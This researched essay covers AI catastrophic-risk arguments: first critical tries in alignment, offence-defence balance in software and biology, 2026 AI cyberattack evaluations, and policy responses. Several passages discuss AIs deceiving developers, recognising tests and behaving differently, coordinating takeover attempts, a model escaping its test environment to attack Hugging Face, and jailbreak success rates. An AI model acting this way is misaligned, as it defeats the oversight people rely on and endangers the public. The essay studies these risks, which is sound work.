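Christiano expects much of what developers learn from weak AIs to carry over to strong ones. In his view, developers can study deception in weak AIs and, if they solve it, move on to the problems that deception would have hidden. They can also keep training an AI as it gradually becomes more capable, so they don't have to make one big leap from weak to strong systems. He also expects AIs to speed up safety research before they are capable of taking over.

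A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that gradual progress might not help, because small steps are useful only if the early ones show some sign of the danger. If we are worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, it is no use testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then two-tenths, and so on.

Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) points out that having only one try isn't alarming in itself. Taking a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because if the water is fatally poisoned, the drinker can't learn from the mistake. People drink it anyway because poison is so unlikely. Yudkowsky therefore needs a separate reason to expect failure, and the difference between weak and strong AIs is meant to provide it.

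Carlsmith also thinks people may be able to avoid some critical tries, which in his account begin when AI first becomes able to take over if it chooses to. People could prevent any single AI from reaching that point by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it. Stopping a group of AIs from reaching it together would be harder, since people would probably need some of those AIs to restrain the others. Blocking communication between the AIs might help, but they could still act at the same time without a shared plan, for example if a war gave them all an opportunity. If their attempts were months apart, people would have a better chance of dealing with each one.

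In the discussion under *Irretrievability*, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks describes the dispute as quantitative. In his view, each more capable generation of AI brings some chance of an irreversible catastrophe, and work on earlier generations lowers that chance. He thinks such work can lower it substantially, and that Yudkowsky hasn't engaged with the best reasons for thinking so.

Small differences in how reliably solutions carry over from weaker AIs to a dangerous one can greatly change the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Suppose a dangerous AI presents ten problems, any of which would be fatal if unsolved, and developers have a solution to each that worked on weaker AIs. If each solution has an independent 99% chance of still working, there is a 90% chance that all ten do. If each has a 90% chance, this falls to 35%, and if each has a 50% chance, to 0.1%. Nobody knows which of these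 figures is closest to the truth.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. He thinks a single try might go well about two times in three. With two independent tries, the chance that at least one went badly would be 56%. Competition between companies makes him more pessimistic, and he puts the chance of failure on their current plans at 80% or 90%. He also sees ways to make the problem easier. If tests closely matched real conditions and the AI didn't recognise them as tests, the critical try would no longer really be the first. Monitoring and extra safeguards could make it less critical by making people more likely to survive a failure.

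Another reply is that an AI trying to take over might also get only one try. Germany had one chance to conquer France in 1940, and it succeeded, so having only one try doesn't by itself make failure likely. A single contest also gives the weaker side a better chance than a series does. A player who wins 70% of games against an opponent will win a best-of-five match 84% of the time. But this barely helps people if the AI would win almost every game. And if people didn't notice a failed first attempt, the AI could try again, whereas people couldn't recover from a successful one.

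### First attempts that worked

People sometimes get complicated and dangerous things right the first time. Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing of July 1969. He attributes such successes to practice in lower-stakes situations similar enough to the real one.

The Apollo programme fits this explanation well. Apollo 8 took astronauts around the Moon in December 1968, Apollo 9 tested the landing craft in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 flew it to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface. That left mainly the final descent, the landing and the take-off for Apollo 11 to do for the first time. The engineers understood the physics, and they faced no adversary trying to make the mission fail. They had also learned from a fire on the ground in 1967, which killed three astronauts and led NASA to redesign the spacecraft. The Soviet Union never test-fired the complete first stage of its Moon rocket,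 the N1, before launching it, and all four launches failed.

Viking 1 was the first spacecraft to land successfully on Mars, according to *On this day in space! Aug. 7, 1980*. Its engineers had a test lander on Earth, and according to Solar Views, specialists used it to diagnose a faulty battery charger on Viking 2 while the probe was on its way to Mars. Viking 2 was also lucky, because it stopped sending data eight minutes after launch but resumed six minutes later.

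Yudkowsky and Carlsmith chose their cases to make a point, so we can't use them to estimate how often first attempts succeed. Less selective records are mixed. A former aerospace engineer who commented on Yudkowsky's essay reports that, in the years up to about 2009, roughly half of all cubesats (small, cheap satellites that are often student projects) failed within days of launch or never made contact. Professional missions also fail. *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* reviews a series of NASA missions that began with successes, including a test of a new kind of engine, and ended with the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, Mars Polar Lander and the two small Deep Space 2 probes that travelled with the lander.

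We could learn little about AI from even a complete record of space missions unless the two were alike in relevant ways. The comparison is too optimistic in one way, because AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood rockets, and an AI, unlike a rocket, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. It is too pessimistic in another, because developers can repeat an experiment on a weak AI thousands of times, while a space agency may get to launch a probe only once.

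Developers can gather better evidence by checking whether a solution that works on one generation of AI also works on the next without adjustment. A long run of successes would be a good reason for optimism, but all of them would come from AIs that weren't yet able to take over.

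## Whether attack or defence gains as technology improves

Many attackers and defenders get more than one try, and their tools improve between tries. In Anderson's example of the million bugs, Paddy, the attacker, finds about one bug in a year, and there is a 99% chance that Brian, the defender, hasn't found the same one. If both had tools that searched a thousand times faster, Paddy would find about 1,000 bugs in a year, but Brian would find all except about 45 of the million. The chance that Paddy had found any of those 45 would be only 4%. Brian has 10,000 times as many hours as Paddy in both cases, so the attacker's advantage can disappear just because both sides can do more.

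### Why there is no single balance

Researchers who study war often express the offence-defence balance as the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. If an invader must spend $3 million on forces for every $1 million the defender spends, the balance is 3 to 1, which favours defence.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that a fixed ratio assumes the size of the conflict doesn't matter. If an attacker spending $3 million can just beat a defender spending $1 million, then $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million. A fixed ratio also treats success as all or nothing, although a cyberattack on a country's infrastructure may partly succeed. They replace the ratio with a function F(*A*, *D*), the success an attacker can expect from investing *A* against a defender who invests *D*. The balance can then shift as both sides invest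 more, even if the ratio between their investments stays the same.

The ratio also depends on who is attacking whom, and for what. An essay on the blog The Course Correct describes a hypothetical country that would have to spend three times as much as its mountainous neighbour to capture half of the neighbour's territory. It might need to spend only as much as the neighbour to capture all of it, because the neighbour has too few people to defend the whole country. The neighbour might be able to attack for a sixth of what the first country would have to spend on defence. Both countries would then have a reason to strike first, even though the mountains protect one of them.

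Better defences can even make an attack more likely. In the same essay, the first country builds walls along its borders. Another neighbour has never used its biological weapons for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people, and the walls remove that fear.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) is less worried about new technology, partly because a graph of death rates in conflict shows no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, accepts that this stability is interesting but objects that deaths don't measure the balance. A model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* shows how deaths could fall while attacking became easier. In the model, two states decide how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, and worst when attack has a moderate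 one, because they then spend heavily on arms and fight large wars. If attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and smaller.

### More soldiers and more missiles

Garfinkel and Dafoe's main result is that growing investment often favours attack at first and defence later. One of their examples is an invasion across a border with ten crossing points. Suppose at most 1,000 soldiers can usefully fight at each point, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender he meets. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so he spreads his army evenly, while the attacker concentrates his.

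With 1,000 soldiers on each side, the defender has 100 at each point, and 800 attackers break through. With 2,000 or 3,000 on each side, 1,200 break through. With 4,000 the number drops to 800, and with 5,000 nobody gets through. A small defending army leaves weak points that the attacker can overwhelm, but one that is large enough can hold the whole border.

The same pattern appears whenever four conditions hold. Full defence of a point must be able to stop an attack there, and the defender must eventually have enough resources to defend every point fully. Until then, the defence must have gaps that the attacker can exploit, and success at one point must count as success overall. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France in 1940 hadn't yet reached full defence. It left its border with Belgium without Maginot Line forts, partly because of the cost, so France might have done better in a war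 where both sides had twice the resources.

Missile attacks on a ship probably don't fit the pattern. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its target, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. On average, one missile hits if the attacker fires ten, and a hundred hit if it fires 1,000. If one hit is enough to sink the ship, its chance of survival is 35% against ten missiles and about 1 in 38,000 against a hundred. To block every path, the defender would need so many interceptors that they would get in one another's way.

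### Paddy and Brian with faster tools

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software. Anderson's figures make the effect easy to see. Suppose better tools multiply both sides' search hours by *k*, and Brian fixes every bug as soon as he finds it. After a year Paddy has found about *k* bugs, and the chance that Brian has missed any particular one is e^(−0.01*k*). The average number of bugs that Paddy knows about and Brian doesn't is therefore about

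*k* × e^(−0.01*k*)

This is 1 at the start, rises to about 37 at *k* = 100, and drops below 1 when *k* passes about 650. These figures are in the second column of the table. The other two columns show the figures if Brian doesn't fix everything at once.

| Increase in both sides' search hours (*k*) | Paddy's usable bugs if Brian fixes all he finds | If one in ten of the bugs he finds stays unfixed | If he can fix only 10,000 a year |
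|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 37 | 43 | 99 |
| 300 | 15 | 43 | 297 |
| 650 | 1 | 66 | 643 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 100 | 990 |

An average below 1 doesn't make the army safe, because Paddy needs only one bug. At *k* = 650 he has about a 62% chance of holding at least one, roughly what he had at the start. Brian has to get well past that point to be better off than he was before anybody had the new tools.

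Faster tools don't let Paddy skip the dangerous stage either. At *k* = 1,000, his stock of usable bugs still climbs to about 37, but it peaks five weeks into the year and has almost vanished by the end of the year. At the original speed, the peak would come after a century.

Slow patching can remove the later benefit to the defender. A fixed delay does limited damage. If every fix took three months, Paddy would have five usable bugs at *k* = 650 instead of one. The damage is much greater if repairs don't keep up with discoveries. If Brian's programmers can fix only 10,000 bugs a year however many he finds, almost every improvement in the tools benefits Paddy.

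The model leaves out the new bugs that Brian's colleagues keep adding, and he has to find bugs faster than they add them. It also assumes that the two sides find bugs independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated tools to lead both sides to more of the same bugs, which helps the defender. They therefore call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, but think defenders would clearly gain if their tools ever found most of the flaws in their systems.

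### An AI attack on an empty building

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published the result of its hardest simulated attack on a company network. The designers gave the network strong security and didn't plant a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models took control of the target without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12.

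The attack was also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it.

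The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was there to notice the intruder and respond. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. A setup error exposed internal services that the models should have had to break in to reach, one of Windows' own protections was off, and the software lacked recent updates. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

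The result is therefore good evidence that attacking has become much easier, but it doesn't show which side gains overall. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, AISI increased *A* and left *D* where it was. Real defenders can increase *D*, for example by running the same model against their own network and repairing whatever it exploits. They can also watch for intruders. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks defenders could detect such attacks, but that detection helps only if they react in time. An intruder who needs 15 hours can start one evening and finish the next morning, so defenders may have to react overnight.

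Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more modest abilities in a separate test, which used challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

The safeguards that AISI switched off make a difference in public use. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of test requests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI tries to prevent this by monitoring accounts across conversations and applying stricter rules to those it considers risky.

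Safeguards of this kind don't restrict someone who has their own copy of a model. Peter Haigh, an NCSC official quoted by Help Net Security, expects downloadable models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, since they trail the best models by four to six months. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could already break into some British companies' networks unaided.

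### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders are using the same kind of AI to find flaws before attackers do. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox web browser within two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them highly serious (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). Mozilla later found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

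In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that several partners were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. If attackers' tools improved as much, *k* would be 10 in Paddy and Brian's contest, and Paddy would have nine usable bugs instead of one. Real software differs from Anderson's example in too many ways for us to tell where we are on the curve, but it isn't obvious that a tenfold improvement is enough to reach the part where defenders gain.

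Anthropic wrote in the same update that the difficulty had moved from finding flaws to checking and fixing them. Some volunteers who maintain open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, asked the company to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That figure was probably too low, because the project was only weeks old and the average left out flaws that hadn't been patched yet.

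By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, or 6% (figures reproduced by Openwall, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087, and maintainers had patched 629, or 12% (Anthropic's public tally, 2026). The number of reported flaws without a patch had tripled to about 4,500, even though the share patched had doubled. About 30,000 more possible flaws had yet to be checked or reported. Anthropic adds that a released patch may not be widely installed.

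Critics dispute how much the project has achieved. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), written in June, the security expert Schneier found it strange that so few flaws had patches and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why this figure is lower than 629. The 217 are the entries that the ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. It also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

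Many of the reports are also less useful than the totals suggest. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they checked, but they checked only 17% of the total, and some unchecked reports went straight to maintainers who had agreed to take them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't security flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Six were real but minor, and VulnCheck lists the other nine as undecided. False reports take up time that maintainers could have spent on repairs, so careless searching can slow patching.

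The backlog can be avoided. Companies repairing their own code used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says this was largely because they didn't have to go through volunteers. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 reports from KIberblick, which runs a small search and checks each finding before reporting it. Both cases suggest that defenders would now gain more from money and staff for repairs than from even faster searching.

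VulnCheck's records may also be evidence against the assumption that two searchers rarely find the same bug. Nearly a quarter of the entries in Anthropic's ledger (1,654 of 7,349) are marked as duplicates, and VulnCheck thinks other people increasingly find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Some of the duplicates may be repeats within Anthropic's own findings. But if attackers' tools find the same bugs as defenders' tools at anything like this rate, Brian's searching protects the army much more than Anderson's example implies.

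### What real incidents can tell us

VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. It takes this as a sign that the flaws matter less than Anthropic suggested at the launch. The figure is hard to interpret, though, because attackers would also leave a flaw unused if defenders had fixed it in time. In Anderson's example, Paddy would never have found nearly all the bugs that Brian finds, but Brian has to look for them all because he can't tell which ones Paddy would find.

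Fixing software flaws would stop only some attacks. A 2025 Verizon report, cited in IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026), found that about one in five security incidents, excluding those caused by mistakes or misuse, began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw. The rest began in other ways, such as with a stolen password, and some attackers would switch to those methods if flaws became scarce. The report is too old to reflect the AI models of 2026.

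AI has carried out attacks outside tests. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, in which AI did almost all the work, and a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 by a model that had escaped its test environment. It also mentions reports that suspected Chinese attackers used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country that August. Booz Allen is a consultancy that urges the United States to invest more in this area, and its list of successful attacks doesn't show how many others failed. To find out which side is gaining, we would need to know how the success rate and the damage per attack have changed since both sides got these tools, and counts of flaws and simulated break-ins don't measure that.

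### Why biology is harder to defend

A software company can send one patch to a billion computers almost for free, whereas a vaccine has to go through safety trials, and then someone has to make and deliver a dose for each person. Installing the patch also removes the underlying weakness, but people remain vulnerable to new diseases however many vaccines they get.

The Course Correct quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that biology has an asymmetry between attack and defence, though future technology might shift it towards defence. The essay reports that people who work on biosecurity often agree. Its author thinks some defensive biotechnology is very promising, but new inventions won't be enough without capable institutions to use them. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks using diseases for later work, so their result doesn't settle whether biological defence would eventually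 catch up.

Faster vaccines are one hope. Regulators first authorised a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and an international coalition that funds vaccine research wants to cut this to 100 days. A vaccine that fast would have saved a great many lives, but 100 days might still be too slow on its own. If cases double every three days, one case could in theory become more than eight billion in that time. If people slow the spread so that cases double every ten days, one case becomes only about 1,000. A 100-day vaccine is therefore far more useful to a society that can also slow the spread of a disease.

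Protective equipment can do some of that slowing. Good masks and cleaner indoor air work against airborne diseases in general, including new ones, so people can prepare them in advance. They resemble the compiler that removes a whole class of bugs at once. But masks have to be in the right places before the outbreak, and people have to wear them.

Early detection gives every other measure more time to work. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers, which might reveal a disease before hospitals notice it. Collecting samples achieves little if nobody tests them, as happened in Aum's neighbourhood.

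Defenders do have one advantage in biology that Brian lacks, because they don't have to protect everybody. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, the outbreak shrinks once measures prevent more than two-thirds of those infections. Masks that sometimes fail and vaccines that some people refuse can together be enough. For a disease where each person would infect ten others, the measures would have to prevent more than 90%. But even a shrinking outbreak can kill many people before it ends.

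### When detection comes too late

Early detection helps against a disease because an outbreak takes time to grow. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the US Federal Reserve study the opposite case, in which the harm is complete as soon as somebody acts. They model a financial system in which many firms let AI agents act for them. If all the agents run on the same underlying AI, it becomes a shared cause of failure. Adding more agents doesn't reduce that risk and may make the shared AI a more attractive target.

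One paper proves that, in its model, no amount of monitoring can substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible. In an arms race, it finds that if a firm permanently removes an agent's ability to take some disastrous action, that protection lasts however capable attackers become, whereas monitoring has to improve every time the attackers do.

The proof assumes that a reviewer can't intercept an irreversible action before it takes effect. Under that assumption, monitoring fails because it can only detect what has already happened. Nagaraj and Lee's figures are illustrative, and they leave fitting the model to real data to later work. The proof's practical relevance therefore depends on which actions fit the assumption.

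Many payments don't fit this pattern, because a bank can hold a large transfer until somebody has checked it. In an example from Anthropic's May update, a criminal broke into a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls to set up a $1.5 million transfer, and the bank used Mythos Preview to detect the fraud and stop the payment. Detecting the fraud may help very little once the money has gone through several accounts abroad. A rule that makes large transfers wait an hour can give the bank time to stop a payment it would otherwise have caught too late, but nobody can impose a waiting period on a virus that has already escaped.

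## What follows if safety cannot be guaranteed

Patches, vaccines and delayed payments all lower the chance of disaster, but none reduces it to zero. People who accept this have drawn very different conclusions. Some think nobody should build the most dangerous technologies, some want governments to watch everyone, and three philosophers have argued that safety measures can do more harm than good. The lack of a guarantee can't support all these conclusions by itself, so each must rely on a further premise.

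Reducing risk can prevent catastrophes even when safety cannot be guaranteed. Imagine 100 worlds like ours, each with a 10% risk of catastrophe. About ten will suffer one. If every world cuts its risk to 1%, only about one will, so about nine worlds are spared even though none has a guarantee. Removing the last 1% would guarantee safety but spare only about one more world. If the same risk returns every century, cutting it from 10% to 1% raises the chance of getting through ten centuries from 35% to 90%. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that "the only safety possible is relative" (quoted in Nielsen, 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*).

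### Not building it

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that countries must work together to stop anyone from creating a superintelligence before researchers solve alignment, according to a reader's summary of their book in the forum discussion *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*. Yampolskiy, who doubts anyone could ever control such an AI, also wants developers to stick to narrower systems.

A ban makes sense only if the world would be safer without the technology. Suppose other dangers carry a 4% risk of existential catastrophe, and advanced AI would halve that by helping to develop vaccines and other defences. If AI adds a 5% risk of its own, the total rises to about 6.9%, and a ban is safer. If AI adds only 1%, the total falls to about 3%, and a ban is more dangerous. Yudkowsky doesn't demand a guarantee of safety. He and Soares favour a ban because they think disaster is very likely,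 not just possible.

The ban also has to last, and in *AI Survival Stories* Cappelen and colleagues look for one that could hold for thousands of years. Governments could allow existing systems and forbid more powerful ones, but the line between them would be unclear. They could forbid machine learning altogether or, more drastically, outlaw programming languages. They might enforce the ban by treaty, as with chemical weapons, or people might come to see such research as taboo, as many see human cloning. In each case, a country that broke the ban could gain a great deal. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that a European ban might do little to slow the United States or China.

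*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* describes this problem in terms of a "safety tax", the performance or profit that developers give up to be safe. Building nothing more capable than the AI of 2010 would be very safe, but the tax would be so high that many developers would refuse. A shorter ban would lower the tax, and could still be worthwhile if researchers used the time to learn how to control later systems.

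### Watching people, or improving them

Bostrom's answer to dangers like "easy nukes" is much stronger policing and a global authority that can make every country take part. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI checks the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send the police. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's output.

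The proposal assumes that someone will discover an easy way to cause mass destruction, that enough people would use it, and that the police could recognise them in time. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions the first two assumptions, arguing that technological progress need not continue and that few people want a global catastrophe.

The third assumption is hard to meet because attackers are so rare. In the earlier example, a billion people could each destroy a city, and 1,000 of them would do so each year. Suppose the system catches 99% of them and wrongly accuses only 0.1% of everyone else. Attackers would still destroy ten cities a year, and the police would have a million innocent suspects, about 1,000 for every real attacker. Even at that lower rate of destruction, civilisation might not survive for long.

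Bostrom says the possibility of such dangers is one reason to build the panopticon, to be weighed against others, but he doesn't say that the world should build it. He adds that waiting for a clear threat could be a mistake, because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might spread within days.

Persson and Savulescu would rather change what people want. They think traditional moral education is too slow given the weapons people now have, so they propose research into drugs or other biological treatments that would make people more altruistic and fair. Harris objects that people would lose an important freedom if they couldn't choose to do wrong.

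Even if such a treatment worked, it would have to reach the right people. Suppose ten people in a population of one million are dangerous. Treating a random 99% of the population would give about a 90% chance of reaching all ten. If people could refuse and all ten did, treating everyone else would do nothing to prevent deliberate attacks. Kindness also would not prevent accidents, or stop a well-meaning scientist from publishing a discovery that she wrongly believes to be harmless.

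### Better defences and better recovery

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up the development of technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. He especially favours those that don't concentrate power. He calls this approach "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive or decentralised.

This approach assumes that people can tell defensive technologies from offensive ones and develop them first. The order can matter a great deal. Nielsen gives the example of long-range nuclear missiles, which would be much less dangerous if countries had built an effective missile shield before many of them had missiles. In the earlier example, where ten dangers and ten antidotes arrived in random order, the chance that every antidote came before its danger was about 1 in 1,000. If better funding gave each antidote a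 90% chance of coming first, the chance that all ten did would rise to 35%, and the average number of dangers that arrived before their antidotes would fall from five to one.

Nielsen worries about "dominant recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways to cause a catastrophe that no defence can stop. One example would be an easy method for making a large black hole on Earth, although he thinks this implausible. The only protection against such a recipe would be to avoid the research that leads to it. He quotes von Neumann's warning that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them.

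The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because this would create single points of failure. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly argues that safety-critical industries stay safe by preserving ways to report mistakes, challenge decisions, learn and recover, rather than by eliminating mistakes. It warns that AI could weaken these processes, and that even a modest error rate could then seriously damage an institution.

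Resilience works well against failures that leave some people able to recover. It doesn't help with a catastrophe that kills everyone, and it can't bring back the people killed in a smaller one. Its supporters must therefore believe either that irreversible failures are very unlikely or that other measures will deal with them.

### How much risk regulators accept

Regulators of dangerous industries stopped expecting guarantees of safety long ago. British law requires employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under a test from a 1949 court case about a coal mine, an employer must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

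Suppose 100 workers use a machine for 20 years, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident with it. The expected number of deaths is 0.2. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, removing the risk is worth £400,000. The employer would probably have to install a guard that cost £500,000, because that is only slightly more than the benefit, but could refuse one that cost £50 million.

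Britain's Health and Safety Executive also sets limits. It normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. ALARP matters most between these levels.

Nuclear regulators use similar figures. One US benchmark is that a reactor should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of serious core damage. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors only just met this, one would suffer such damage about every 23 years. Regulators can tolerate that because further barriers should keep most of the radioactive material inside. Aviation regulators also accept that some aircraft will crash when they set a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

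These standards don't carry over easily to global catastrophes. If an activity had a 1 in a million chance per year of killing everyone, the risk to each person would be at the edge of what the Health and Safety Executive regards as broadly acceptable. But with eight billion people at risk, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000 a year, and nobody would survive an accident to learn from it.

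### Kent's question

Kent, the physicist who criticised the collider risk assessments, asked how improbable a global catastrophe has to be before an experiment can go ahead. He found that nobody seemed to have examined this seriously.

Kent's earliest example is the American atomic bomb project. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first bomb test if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found no calculation that produced such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the project, thought Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too high. Kent still concludes that Compton probably regarded three in a million as roughly the highest acceptable risk. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of that size amounts to almost 7,000 expected deaths.

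Kent makes the same calculation for the New York collider. Multiplying the physicists' upper limit on the risk, two in a hundred million, by the six billion people then alive gives up to 120 deaths on average. Kent argues that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd". But if we ignored the number of people at risk, we would have to treat a 1 in a million chance of killing one person like a 1 in a million chance of killing everybody.

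Kent then derives a stricter limit from British rules on radioactive waste. Where an accident might kill about five people, these rules required operators to keep reducing the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it fell below 1 in a million. Killing six billion people is about a billion times worse, so the limit should be about a billion times lower, or 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If humanity could otherwise keep a population of ten billion for another billion years, extinction would also prevent about 10¹⁷ future lives. Counting those lives lowers the limit to 10⁻²² per year.

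Some people involved in the collider decisions considered a much looser rule, the "asteroid test". Under this rule, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, which Kent puts at around one in a billion per year. Kent objects that an unavoidable danger doesn't excuse an avoidable one. The fact that everyone eventually dies wouldn't excuse a company that killed 10,000 people a year.

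| Standard | Highest acceptable risk | Average deaths among six billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million, once | 18,000 |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion per year | 6 per year |
| Radiation rules, counting people alive now | 10⁻¹⁵ per year | 0.000006 per year |
| Radiation rules, counting future lives too | 10⁻²² per year | less than a trillionth per year |

Kent accepts that his strictest limits ignore the benefits of an experiment, which might include discoveries that save many lives. It may also be impossible to show that an experiment meets them. If a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, proving a risk below 10⁻¹⁵ requires showing that the chance of disaster is below 10⁻¹² even if the argument is wrong. Kent thinks more research before an experiment could often substantially lower the upper bound on its risk, and he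 wants people with no stake in the experiment to agree on an acceptable level of risk beforehand. Agreeing beforehand is useful even to someone who finds 10⁻¹⁵ far too strict, because it stops scientists from choosing a standard after they know whether they can meet it.

### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) imagine watching a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, and she might die instead of breaking a few bones.

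They think safety measures for AI may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

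It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. "Failure" here means an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, since clean scalpels don't become more dangerous over time.

Others make similar claims about the second and third premises. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, found three speakers who argued that the damage from a failure grows with an AI's capabilities. Nielsen writes that much alignment research speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

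Cappelen and his co-authors consider three kinds of reply.

Defenders of **Optimism** reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. One reply is that safety measures depend on fallible people, rules and switches, which limits how reliable the measures can be. Another is that safety faces a "perfection barrier", where difficulty can rise faster than precision. Hitting a bullseye that covers 10% of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the central 10% of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again, while causing damage doesn't require such precision. Using AI to improve safety might keep safety and danger roughly in balance, but the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for disaster.

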